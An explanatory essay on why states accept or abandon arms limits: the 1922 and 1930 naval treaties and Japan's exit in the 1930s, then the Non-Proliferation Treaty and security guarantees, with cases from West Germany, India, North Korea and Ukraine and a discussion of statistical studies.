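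Hughes knew how far the Japanese were exaggerating their needs, and he conceded close to the minimum. This made only a small difference in ships. At 65 per cent, Japan's ceiling would have been 341,250 tons. That is 26,250 tons more than it got, or less than one new battleship. Even 70 per cent would have added only 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships. Given how much the ratio mattered to Japanese officers, Hughes might have been wise to concede a little more than he had to.

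The telegram does suggest that Japan gave way under pressure. The navy minister had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. Japan was in a post-war recession, while the United States had fifteen capital ships under construction. President Harding was ready to use this advantage. A month before the conference, he told a journalist that he would begin by talking sweetly to the other powers, but "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it".

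Harding may not have been able to carry out this threat fully, because Congress was reluctant to build more battleships. Maurer argues that Harding and his advisers designed the offer with this in mind. If Japan or Britain rejected so generous a proposal, American opponents of the naval programme would lose their best argument, and the threat would become more credible than it was when Hughes spoke.

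But the telegram's instructions for accepting 60 per cent also mentioned the Pacific defences, which shows what reassurance the Japanese government thought it needed. It is impossible to know whether Japan would have signed without the freeze. The Press Association's *The Naval Ratio*, a dispatch of 14 December 1921, described Japan's acceptance of the ratio as "unconditional", apart from a plea to keep *Mutsu*. Asada, who worked from Japanese records, treats the freeze as part of the bargain, and his account is the better evidence. Most plausibly, American building capacity settled the ratio, and the freeze let the navy minister defend it as safe. He denied any pressure, cabling Tokyo that "Anglo-American coercion is a fantasy", though he was then trying to win his government's approval for the deal.

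The two Katos drew opposite conclusions from American wealth. The minister believed that industry would decide a long war, so a poorer country should avoid both a naval race and a war. Kato Kanji reasoned that the United States needed few ships in peacetime because it could turn its factories to war production once fighting began, whereas Japan had no such reserve and needed a large fleet from the start. In his view, even equal limits would have favoured the Americans, so 70 per cent was already a concession. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, a witness heard him shout that war with America had begun. The treaty addressed Japan's security fears as its navy minister understood them, but it did not reduce the fears of his chief naval expert.

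### France and parity with Italy

France had more to complain about after the conference, though in practice it had less to lose. Its delegates asked for 350,000 tons of capital ships and got 175,000, the same as Italy. The Americans had at first been willing to give France as much as Japan, but Britain wanted a fleet equal to the Japanese and French fleets combined. On 16 December Hughes sent the French a firm letter, saying that the success of the conference depended on them and that a country with so much to rebuild should not be spending its money on battleships. Because the United States was France's main creditor, the letter carried an implied threat. Two days later Aristide Briand, the French premier, gave way on capital ships, provided that the limits did not extend to lighter vessels.

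Joel Blatt, in Goldstein and Maurer, shows that this did very little harm to the French navy. Its plans since 1920 had focused on cruisers and submarines, because its main task in a war would be to bring colonial troops from North Africa across the Mediterranean. The navy minister told a council in Paris that he would not spend "one centime" on the battleships that France was entitled to build. Briand regretted that nobody had told him this earlier, since he could have traded battleships for other things. Parity with Italy was also partly fictional, because France meant to build more light ships than Italy could afford, and France kept its existing lead in battleships because neither country had to scrap anything immediately.

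France feared Germany most, although the Versailles treaty had left Germany with only a small navy. Britain and the United States had promised in 1919 to guarantee French security, but the promise lapsed. Briand hoped to revive it at Washington and quickly saw that he could not. Blatt suggests that a joint and open-ended guarantee, which nobody offered, might have tempted France to accept limits on cruisers and submarines, though the choice would still have been difficult. France accepted the limit that did not affect its defence and rejected the one that did, which is some evidence that a state will refuse a limit if no one addresses its security fears.

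### What the treaty left uncapped

The treaty restricted each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but let every power build as many as it liked. It set no limits on destroyers, submarines or aircraft. Hughes had wanted to extend the ratios to the smaller ships. France demanded 330,000 tons of light ships and 90,000 tons of submarines, while Britain wanted to abolish submarines. When Britain failed to get them abolished, it refused to limit the ships that hunted submarines. Its reason, Salmond recorded, was that during the war an average of nine or ten German submarines operating near the British coast had tied down at least 3,000 anti-submarine craft.

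Salmond especially regretted the omission of aircraft, because the powers had stopped improving battleships but could still develop what might prove the most dangerous threat to them. The omissions also changed the ratio's value. Maurer finds that Japan and France built cruisers and submarines to make up for their smaller battle fleets. This freedom made the limit easier for them to accept, but it also moved the competition into ships outside the ratio, and Britain and the United States were soon quarrelling over cruisers too.

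## Why did Japan leave the naval treaties in the 1930s?

In June 1927, Britain, Japan and the United States met at Geneva to extend the treaty limits to cruisers and other smaller ships. France and Italy stayed away. The Americans wanted to apply the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, with 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain and 180,000 for Japan. The British thought they needed seventy cruisers, or about 560,000 tons, to protect the empire's trade. Japan wanted 70 per cent of whatever the Americans had. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the American admiral Hilary Jones warned the Japanese just before the talks that the alternative to 60 per cent was a race backed by America's "unlimited wealth". The conference broke up in August with nothing signed, not because of Japan's demand but because Britain and the United States, which had accepted equality with each other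 in principle, could not agree on how many cruisers that meant.

After the Wall Street crash of 1929, all three governments wanted to cut spending, and warships were an easy place to start. They met again in London in January 1930. An American senator, David Reed, and a Japanese ambassador, Tsuneo Matsudaira, worked out the compromise that became the London Naval Treaty:

| Class | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share |
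|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

Japan thus got almost exactly 70 per cent overall, but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, which carried 8-inch guns and which admirals on both sides considered essential in a battle. To soften this, the United States agreed to put off completing the last of its eighteen heavy cruisers until 1938, so Japan would have 72 per cent of the American heavy-cruiser tonnage in 1935 and then fall towards 60. Japan also got equality in submarines, but at a level below the roughly 78,000 tons it had built or was building and wanted to keep.

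### The Treaty Faction and the Fleet Faction

The compromise split the Japanese navy. The Treaty Faction, based in the Navy Ministry, agreed with the late Kato Tomosaburo that Japan could not afford a naval race with the United States. The Fleet Faction was strongest on the Naval General Staff, whose chief in 1930 was Kato Kanji. A Japan Society review of Sadao Asada's history of the navy traces the demand for 70 per cent to the defence plan of 1907, and dates the fight between staff and ministry from Kato Tomosaburo's death in 1923. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to follow this fight through a decade that had seemed tranquil.

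Kato Kanji insisted that the empire's honour and safety required a clear 70 per cent ratio in cruisers. Osachi Hamaguchi, the prime minister, replied that refusing the compromise could start a naval race that Japan would lose. Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of State, hinted in London that the United States and Britain might sign without Japan. Emperor Hirohito told Hamaguchi to make every effort to conclude a treaty, and Kato gave way and soon resigned. That November a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died of his wounds the following year.

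In September 1931 Japanese army officers began conquering Manchuria without their government's approval, and in 1933 Japan announced that it was leaving the League of Nations. By then the Fleet Faction was taking over the navy. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) describes how the navy forced out senior officers who had supported the London treaty, and how new regulations gave the chief of staff, rather than the cabinet, final authority over the size of the fleet.

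In 1934, when the three powers began preparing for the next conference, Japan asked for a "common upper limit", a single ceiling for all three navies. The others refused, and on 29 December Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. The second London conference opened a year later. Admiral Nagano, the chief Japanese delegate, proposed the common limit again. The others refused again, and his delegation walked out on 15 January 1936. In March the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that limited the size of ships and guns but not the number of ships.

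### Did the ratio leave Japan insecure?

Japan's demands grew while its fleet was catching up with the American one, whereas if insecurity had driven it out of the treaties, they should have grown as its fleet fell behind. The United States had spent years below its treaty allowance, and in the mid-1920s Congress authorised eight heavy cruisers but funded only two. At the end of 1933, according to Hall, the American navy was 157,280 tons short of its limit under the London treaty and the Japanese navy was 600 tons short. If the whole shortfall was in the classes shown in the table, the Americans had about 369,000 tons and the Japanese about 366,000. Hall therefore writes that Japan had achieved "effective parity" by 1934. Yet in 1932 Japan had asked for a ratio of 11:8 in battleships, and a year later its admirals were demanding full equality.

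A defender of this explanation can answer that the admirals feared Japan's position would weaken. In July 1933 President Roosevelt used money from a job-creation programme to fund 32 warships, and in March 1934 Congress authorised 102 more. All these ships were within the treaty limits, but Japan had nearly reached its own limit and could not respond without leaving the treaties. In January 1936 a Japanese spokesman, reported in *Naval Policy*, said that American building up to the treaty limits was causing uneasiness in Japan. In heavy cruisers, a fall from 72 to 60 per cent of the American tonnage would, by Lanchester's square law, cut Japan's relative fighting strength from 52 per cent to 36. Such a fall would have alarmed Powell's declining state, which acts while it still has an advantage.

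But leaving the treaty made Japan's prospects worse. Hall finds that American officials were confident they could outbuild Japan in an unrestricted race, so the limits protected Japan as much as they confined it. A government concerned only with safety would have had good reason to keep the limits on its richer rival, as Hamaguchi had argued.

Japan's leaders may have misjudged their chances in a naval race. Grew (1934), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, told Washington that Japan had based its naval policy on the belief that the United States would never build up to treaty strength. If he was right, years of American under-building had made a race look winnable. This would be a version of the worked example above in which the lagging state leaves because it thinks its chance of catching up has risen, except that Japan's real chance had hardly improved. The under-building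 also made later American construction look like a new threat, although the new ships only filled an allowance that Japan had accepted in 1930. Grew wrongly expected Japan to seek a compromise rather than invite a race.

The Japanese proposal deserves to be taken seriously as a request for security. In a statement printed in *Full Security*, the government said that the ratio no longer protected Japan and that the powers should abolish or drastically reduce offensive weapons. Ambassador Saito said that Japan would discard half its navy in return for a common limit, according to *Naval Treaty Denounced*. A low common limit would have made an American attack across the Pacific much harder.

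It would also have made it much harder for the United States, which had a second ocean to guard, to defend the Philippines. Hull (1934) replied in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security, not equal armaments. This argument clearly served American interests, but the difficulty was real. A limit that made the Fleet Faction feel safe would have left Japan supreme in the western Pacific, and the invasion of Manchuria had shown Japan's neighbours how it might use that power.

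### A grievance useful to naval officers

Perhaps the officers of the Fleet Faction wanted the grievance more than the extra ships. If so, Japan's demands should have followed the struggle for power in Tokyo, and concessions should not have satisfied the faction. Events fit this explanation fairly well. The London treaty gave Japan 70 per cent overall, but the faction fought it harder than it had fought the treaty of 1922. After its opponents had retired, the faction asked for equality. It also had a rival at home in the army, which was competing with the navy for money and was helped by tension with the Soviet Union along the Manchurian border.

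The navy also tried to persuade the public. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's public relations, finds that well-connected journalists had argued the two factions' cases through the 1920s, and that the navy began to make its own case directly from the middle of 1933. Grew noticed that the press joined the navy in claiming that Japan could not defend its shores without equality, yet also boasted that the Japanese navy was already stronger than the American one. When the Privy Council approved the notice of withdrawal, senior officers joyfully sent the news by wireless to their commanders, according to *Denounced by Japan*.

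But ambition does not explain why the grievance prevailed. Kato Kanji did not invent the military argument, since American planners had made similar calculations about the ratio. The 1930 treaty also left his faction's main demand, on heavy cruisers, unmet. The faction had made its case in 1922 and 1930 and lost both times, so something else must help explain its victory after 1931. The army's success in Manchuria is an obvious candidate, since it made defiance popular and left cautious ministers afraid for their lives.

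### Could any limit have survived Japan's aims in China?

Japan's expansion in China is a third explanation. A government that planned to dominate East Asia would eventually have to keep the American navy out, and no limit acceptable to Washington would let it do so. Grew wrote that some Japanese officers and nationalists wanted to gain political control of China, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies one step at a time. Goldstein and Maurer likewise conclude that Japan's security depended on both the naval balance and a settlement of its claims on the Asian mainland. American diplomats kept the two issues apart in public. One telegram published by the U.S. State Department advised against condemning Japan for ending the naval treaty, which it had a right to do, and described Japan's breach of the Nine-Power Treaty on China as the illegal act.

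The timing supports this explanation, because Japan invaded Manchuria before it demanded naval equality. But Japan already had ambitions in China in 1915, when it presented its Twenty-One Demands, and it still signed in 1922. The treaties had not prevented the conquest of Manchuria. If anything, they helped, because the freeze on Pacific bases kept American power at a distance, and Japan gave up that protection by leaving. If conquest on the mainland had required leaving the treaties, the army should have been the first to demand it. Instead, according to the Naval Institute's history, Japanese generals and diplomats warned the admirals against provoking an arms race.

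The war in China did make a compromise harder to offer. The head of the State Department's Far Eastern division argued in 1934 that Washington should refuse any agreement that made Japan relatively stronger, and could view the cancellation of a conference "with equanimity". Roosevelt proposed cutting every navy by a fifth while keeping the same ratio. For battleships, this would have reduced the gap between the American and Japanese ceilings from 210,000 tons to 168,000, but it would not have addressed the objections of officers who opposed the ratio itself.

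### New weapons and ships outside the limits

The 1922 bargain relied on distance to protect Japan from the American fleet, and by 1940 it would protect Japan less well than it had at first. By the mid-1930s the United States was planning submarines and aircraft carriers with twice the range of earlier ones, which could operate far across the Pacific without a base at Manila or Guam. The treaty limits had encouraged this, because American admirals who lacked forward bases had to design a fleet that could manage without them.

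New weapons technology probably weakened Japan's reasons for staying in the naval treaties, but Japan's actions suggest that it did not cause the exit. If it had, Japan should have asked for tighter rules on the new weapons and built them once it was free to. Japan did propose restricting carriers as offensive weapons, which supports the technology explanation, but the London treaty had already closed the largest gap in the original limits by capping cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The Office of the Historian's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, Japan, 1931–1941* records that after leaving, Japan refused to limit the calibre of battleship guns or exchange information about new ships. Japan then spent heavily on *Yamato* and *Musashi*, the largest battleships ever built, although the treaties had controlled battleships better than any other type of ship. The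 men who took Japan out of the treaties were still preparing for a great battle between lines of battleships.

The struggle inside the navy best explains when Japan left and why its demands rose after each concession. Fears about Japan's security gave the Fleet Faction an argument that other Japanese could believe, and the crisis in Manchuria brought down the politicians who might have resisted the faction. Governments had also lost their economic reason to limit arms. In the 1920s they expected lower arms spending to bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s building warships was reviving their economies, fastest of all in Japan.

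### Did the treaty reward the country that left it?

In *AI Dialogue with China* (2026), the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, urged the United States to talk to China about AI but sign no agreement. It cited the naval treaty as a warning, arguing that the treaty did not restrain competition and "favored the party willing to defect". By its account, Japan withdrew in 1934 and began unrestricted construction while its former partners had organised their navies around limits Japan no longer recognised.

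The dates suggest that leaving the treaties did not give Japan a head start in building battleships. Japan gave notice in 1934, but as Hull pointed out at the time, the limits stayed in force until the end of 1936, so everyone had two years' warning. Japan used that time to design its giant ships in secret, but its rivals also prepared. Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits expired. The United States began one that October, and Japan began *Yamato* in November.

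Japan did not win the naval race that followed. It completed two new battleships before its defeat, while the United States completed ten. In January 1936 Hector Bywater, a British naval journalist quoted in *The Withdrawal*, predicted that Japan's exit would give the United States the world's greatest navy by 1942. Japanese planners estimated in 1941 that their fleet was about 70 per cent as strong as the American one and would fall to about 30 per cent by 1944. This forecast gave them a reason to go to war quickly. The collapse of the limits was therefore dangerous for everyone, but it is a poor example of a state gaining by leaving a treaty.

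R Street's argument is stronger as a claim about complacency. In their introduction, Goldstein and Maurer blame the naval limits for the slowness of British and American rearmament in the 1930s. The 1936 treaty also handicapped its signatories. Britain kept to 14-inch guns because a redesign would have delayed its badly needed battleships by eighteen months. The Americans used an escape clause to fit 16-inch guns to two ships whose armour could withstand only 14-inch shells. But the earlier treaties cannot explain why the American navy was 157,280 tons below what they allowed. Congress had decided not to pay for the missing ships, and it might well have decided the same without any treaty.

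The treaties also brought savings in the 1920s. Military spending took nearly half of Japan's budget before the Washington conference, and the naval part roughly halved within five years. By the budget for 1935–36, according to Grew, the army and navy were again taking about 47 per cent. The Naval Institute's history reports that historians generally agree the limits reduced spending and promoted harmony between the powers, though it adds that they did not end naval competition. In the treaty's first five years, Britain laid down nearly twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined. But the battleship race had stopped, and for about a decade the three powers avoided a serious crisis in the Pacific.

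### How far Japan's fears governed what it did

Japan signed in 1930 although the head of its naval staff thought the terms unsafe. It was partly reassured by the delay in American cruisers and by equality in submarines, and pressured by Stimson's threat to sign without it. Hamaguchi's government also feared a naval race more than the ratio. An agreement therefore had to satisfy whoever had the power to sign, which in 1930 was still the civilian cabinet. The Geneva conference failed over a dispute between the two strongest navies, so addressing the weaker state's fears might not have been enough.

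Japan broadly kept to its tonnage limits while they were in force, but this owed less to reassurance than one might expect, and the Fleet Faction resented the limits for fourteen years. A large violation would have been hard to hide and would have given Congress a reason to build more warships. Until about 1933 Japan also had little need to cheat, because it could still add ships legally while the Americans left much of their allowance unused. It did cheat in smaller ways. The *Mogami*-class cruisers came out well over their declared 8,500 tons, and the navy designed them so that it could replace their 6-inch guns with 8-inch ones, which it did after the limits had expired.

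The end of the treaty is the strongest evidence that security fears matter. The 1922 terms had satisfied Kato Tomosaburo, but they lost support once he had died, his followers had retired and the American fleet was growing again. By then, better terms probably could not have saved the limits, because Japan's leaders would accept only equality, which would have made everyone else in the western Pacific insecure instead.

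## Did security guarantees keep states from building nuclear weapons?

The naval treaties left the weaker powers with smaller fleets, but the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) barred all but five of its members from having any nuclear weapons. Yet according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), more than 190 countries have signed it and only North Korea has withdrawn. If weaker states accept limits only when their security fears are addressed, then either a great many fears were addressed after 1968 or most of these states had little to fear.

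### The bargain of 1968

Article IX of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Any other state could join only by renouncing nuclear weapons, and no later test could make it a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

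The other members promise in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires them to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their peaceful nuclear activities, a duty the five do not share. In return, Article IV gives them a right to civilian nuclear energy and to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and disarmament, but sets no deadline or numerical targets.

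Neither promise does much for a state that fears attack. Civilian nuclear technology makes a country richer, but it may also bring the country closer to a bomb. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), in *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, report a finding by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow that countries receiving certain kinds of IAEA help, especially with the nuclear fuel cycle, were more likely to acquire weapons. States that already wanted a bomb may have been the most eager to ask for that help.

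The treaty's main security benefit was that a member's neighbours gave up the bomb too, and inspectors checked that they had. This could help a great deal if a country's most likely enemy was another non-nuclear state, but it offered much less to a country that feared one of the five nuclear powers the treaty recognised.

### Promises from the Security Council

States in that position asked for more. The great powers responded on 19 June 1968, shortly before the treaty opened for signature, with the UN Security Council's *Resolution 255 (1968)*. The Council recognised that nuclear aggression against a non-nuclear state would require its permanent members to act immediately. It also welcomed "the intention expressed by certain States" to help any treaty member that suffered such an attack or threat. Diplomats call this promise of help a positive assurance, as distinct from a negative assurance,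 which is a promise not to use nuclear weapons against a state.

The resolution was clearly weak because the most likely attackers held vetoes in the Council, and the states offering assistance left themselves free to decide what to provide. The People's Republic of China, which India feared most, did not yet have a seat at the UN and had promised nothing. Ten members voted for the resolution, while Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained.

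The Council tried again on 11 April 1995 with resolution 984 (UN Security Council, *Security assurances*, 1995). The five nuclear powers had just issued negative assurances as well, though all except China reserved the right to use nuclear weapons against a state that attacked them alongside a nuclear ally. Non-aligned countries wanted a binding convention, and *Negative security assurances*, by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, describes their disappointment when the Council again offered only positive assurances. A month later the treaty's members nevertheless agreed to extend it indefinitely, giving up the threat of letting it lapse, which was probably their best means of getting further assurances.

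America's allies had much better protection. The United States had promised by treaty to defend them, and it stationed troops in many of their countries and nuclear weapons in some. A president could hardly ignore an invasion that killed thousands of American soldiers. The allies' interests also differed from those of other non-nuclear states. Reaching Critical Will notes that members of NATO and the European Union have traditionally abstained when the General Assembly votes on negative assurances. In 2011, the vote was 120 to 0, with 57 abstentions. One likely reason is that NATO relied on the possibility that the United States would use nuclear weapons first, so a promise that reassured countries like Algeria could alarm allies like West Germany.

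### West Germany: protection with a threat behind it

West Germany had more reason than most states to want a bomb, with a large Soviet army just across its border. In 1954, as part of the agreements that brought the country into NATO, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer pledged not to manufacture nuclear weapons on German soil, but his government remained interested in them. In 1957 and 1958 his defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, made secret arrangements with France and Italy for joint nuclear work, which de Gaulle stopped when he returned to power. West Germany then hoped for a share in a NATO nuclear fleet, but the United States let the plan lapse in the mid-1960s.

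Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, studied West Germany from 1954 to 1969 and concluded that protecting an ally may not be enough to keep it from building nuclear weapons, and that the patron may also have to threaten to abandon the ally if it goes ahead. The usual explanation for West German restraint is that American protection made a national bomb unnecessary. West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969 and ratified it in 1975.

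A threat to withdraw protection works only if the ally believes the guarantee and thinks it could lose it. A government has nothing to lose by defying its patron if it already expects to be abandoned, and no reason to obey if it expects protection whatever it does. The United States needed West Germans to believe that American troops would stay if they renounced the bomb and might leave if they did not. This promise combined reassurance with pressure, so neither alone should be credited with the whole result.

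Whether West Germany accepted the treaty also depended on whose idea of security prevailed at home, as in Japan in 1930. Some conservatives had compared the treaty to Versailles. Willy Brandt signed it within six weeks of becoming chancellor, partly because he wanted better relations with Moscow and its allies.

### India's refusal

China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear device two years later. During the next three years, Indian diplomats asked the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain for protection against a Chinese nuclear attack. They received no offer they considered credible, and India's policy of staying out of alliances made such an offer difficult to draft. India then refused to sign the NPT.

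The Indian government also objected to the treaty's inequality. China, which had recently beaten India in a war, could keep its weapons because it had tested before 1967, while India would have to renounce them for good. Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister in 1998, called this "nuclear apartheid". His complaint was partly about status, which is not a security fear, but the unequal terms also left India exposed to China.

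India's slow pace makes it hard to tell which motive counted for more. India did not test a device until 1974, described it as peaceful, and did not test again until 1998, whereas one might expect a rapid weapons programme if fear of China had been overwhelming. After the 1998 tests, Prime Minister Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton citing China and Pakistan, though he had an obvious interest in giving a reason that Washington would respect. Still, many governments that resented the treaty's two classes eventually joined it. Unlike them, India had recently lost a war to China, which now had nuclear weapons, and had no ally committed to defending it against another attack.

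This fits the argument in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) that only very powerful states, and weak states without ironclad guarantees, decide the bomb is essential to their security. India's absence from the Non-Proliferation Treaty also gave Pakistan a reason to stay out. But the treaty survived without either country, which suggests that a limit can last even if a few determined states refuse to join, as long as most of the others gain from it.

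### North Korea's accession and exit

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, under Soviet pressure and hoping to get Soviet reactors. It already had a reactor at Yongbyon that could make plutonium. The treaty allowed eighteen months to bring an inspection agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years. When inspectors arrived in 1992, their samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. The IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites. In March 1993 North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect.

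North Korea's security had worsened in the meantime. Moscow opened relations with South Korea in 1990, and North Korean officials warned the Soviet foreign minister that they would have to obtain weapons they had relied on the alliance for. China recognised South Korea two years later. But work on the Yongbyon reactor had begun around 1980, when North Korea's alliances with the Soviet Union and China were both intact, so the loss of protection cannot explain the whole programme.

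In the 1994 Agreed Framework, the United States promised North Korea fuel oil, two modern reactors and formal assurances that it would not attack the country with nuclear weapons. North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years, but it also began secret work on enriching uranium, a second route to the bomb. The promised reactors fell years behind schedule. The arrangement collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea about the enrichment work in 2002. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and it tested a weapon in 2006.

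Defenders of reassurance can point to the eight-year freeze and the late reactors, while sceptics can point to the enrichment, and both have a case. North Korea signed the treaty to get reactors and under pressure from an ally, so its signature was weak evidence of whether it felt safe without a bomb. The notice period also gave little useful warning, because North Korea already had enough plutonium in its spent fuel for several weapons when it left.

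### Ukraine and the Budapest assurances

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads remained in Ukraine. Moscow controlled the codes needed to launch them, so Ukraine had the weapons but could not use them. It might eventually have gained the ability to launch them, but at great expense and with both Washington and Moscow opposed. Ukraine's leaders wanted money, fuel for their power stations and a promise of protection before they gave the warheads up.

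In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to consult if anyone questioned these commitments. If Ukraine suffered an attack or threat involving nuclear weapons, they would seek action from the UN Security Council, where Russia had a veto. American diplomats insisted on the word "assurances" because they thought "guarantees" would imply a duty to fight.

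Ukrainians knew they were taking a risk. At the UN Security Council's *3514th meeting* (1995), which adopted resolution 984, Ukraine's delegate spoke of "thorough and sometimes heated discussions" in parliament and the country before Ukraine joined the NPT. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and ignored Ukraine's request for consultations, then launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Britain and the United States sent weapons and money but no troops, which the Budapest Memorandum did not require.

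Weak assurances, combined with payment and pressure, were enough to get Ukraine to sign, and it complied for decades. This counts against the strictest claim, that a state will sign and comply only if others address its fears. It also clearly shows the commitment problem, because Ukraine gave up a source of power in return for a Russian promise. Ukraine probably could not have kept the arsenal safely, since it would have faced isolation before it gained control of the launch systems. But any government that receives a similar offer now will probably value it less than Ukraine did in 1994.

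### What the statistical studies measure

Four cases cannot show how often guarantees work, so political scientists have compared many countries over many years. Some earlier studies found that a defence pact with a nuclear power made proliferation less likely, while others found no effect. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combined a statistical analysis with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and concluded that guarantees significantly reduce a state's tendency to seek the bomb. States with guarantees were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. According to Gartzke and Kroenig, Bleek and Lorber used improved data and traced why the earlier findings conflicted.

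The quality of the promise also seems to matter. Narang finds that clients are less likely to pursue a bomb, and spend less on defence, when their alliance with a nuclear power is precise and institutionalised. *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (Reiter, 2014) theorises that commitments reduce a state's fear of abandonment but can increase its fear of entrapment, the danger that an ally will drag it into an unwanted war. A threatened country might therefore refuse to host its patron's nuclear weapons, because added protection does not always reassure.

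Research on the treaty itself has produced mixed results. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of thirteen quantitative studies found less proliferation among members, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to improve on these studies in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures, and compared how often the two groups pursued weapons. They estimated that 6.65 per cent of non-members pursued weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent of members.

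That is a large difference, and CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but it also explains why the answer remains uncertain. Governments hide their interest in the bomb, so researchers cannot be sure that two countries that look similar in the data wanted it equally. Few states have ever had a weapons programme, so classifying a few of them differently can change a result.

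### The selection problem

Countries choose whether to join a treaty, so comparing members with non-members can mislead. Suppose 40 of 100 countries are interested in nuclear weapons, and half of these will start a programme whether or not they join a treaty. The other 60 will never start one. If 50 of the uninterested countries and 10 of the interested ones join, 5 of the 60 members will have programmes, or about 8 per cent. Of the 40 non-members, 15 will have programmes, or 37.5 per cent. The treaty will appear to cut proliferation by more than three quarters even though it had no effect.

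With guarantees, the error can go in the opposite direction and make them look less effective than they are. Patrons tend to protect states in danger, which are also the states most likely to want a bomb. Suppose that all threatened states have guarantees, which cut the share seeking weapons from 40 per cent to 20 per cent, and that safe states have no guarantees and 10 per cent of them seek weapons. An analyst comparing the two groups would find protected states twice as likely to seek the bomb as unprotected ones, and might conclude that guarantees are harmful.

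Causation can also run in the other direction. Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that nuclear proliferation both responds to the credibility of guarantees and affects it. If an ally starts a programme partly to win a firmer commitment, the data will show both the programme and a guarantee that the programme helped to create.

Matching and statistical controls reduce these errors when researchers can measure how the countries differ. They do not help much with another problem. Guarantees usually come with conditions, so a country with a nuclear-armed protector also has protection it could lose. Even if Bleek and Lorber's result is correct, it does not show whether allies held back because they felt safe or because they feared losing that protection.

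### The case for pressure

In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries dealing in certain sensitive nuclear technology. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that the threat of sanctions then kept governments that depended on the United States from starting weapons programmes. The governments that went ahead had little American trade or aid to lose, so the sanctions Washington imposed on them usually failed. Counting only imposed sanctions would therefore miss most of the policy's effect.

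This is another selection problem, but this one hides a policy's success. North Korea fits the argument because it had almost no economic ties with the United States to lose. Pakistan shows that the threat also depended on what else Washington wanted. The United States overlooked Pakistan's programme in the 1980s because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan (Dalton 2026, *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*).

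However, the countries most exposed to American sanctions were often those under American protection, so Miller's evidence does not rule out reassurance as an explanation. Changes over time within one country are more informative. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017) examines Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which all moved some way towards nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite bilateral American guarantees. South Korea's military government began its programme around 1971, when President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops. It gave up a planned French plant for extracting plutonium in 1976, after American officials warned that its whole relationship with the United States was at stake. Taiwan lost its defence treaty when the United States recognised Beijing, and the United States shut down Taiwan's secret nuclear work in 1988.

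In both countries, doubt about protection seems to have strengthened the desire for a bomb, and pressure stopped work on it. At most, the evidence probably supports the conclusion that reassurance reduces the number of governments that want nuclear weapons and pressure stops some of those that still want them. The studies cannot show how much each contributed, because the United States nearly always used the two together. Most of the treaty's members do not help settle the question either, because they had neither a nuclear enemy nor the means to build a bomb.

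### Do allies still trust American protection?

The effect of security guarantees may now be facing a new test. Dalton, of the Carnegie Endowment, writes that many American allies no longer see the United States as a reliable protector. He lists Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine as friendly countries where there is now at least some public debate about nuclear options. He thinks such talk, which analysts used to dismiss as hand-wringing or bargaining, has become common enough to take seriously.

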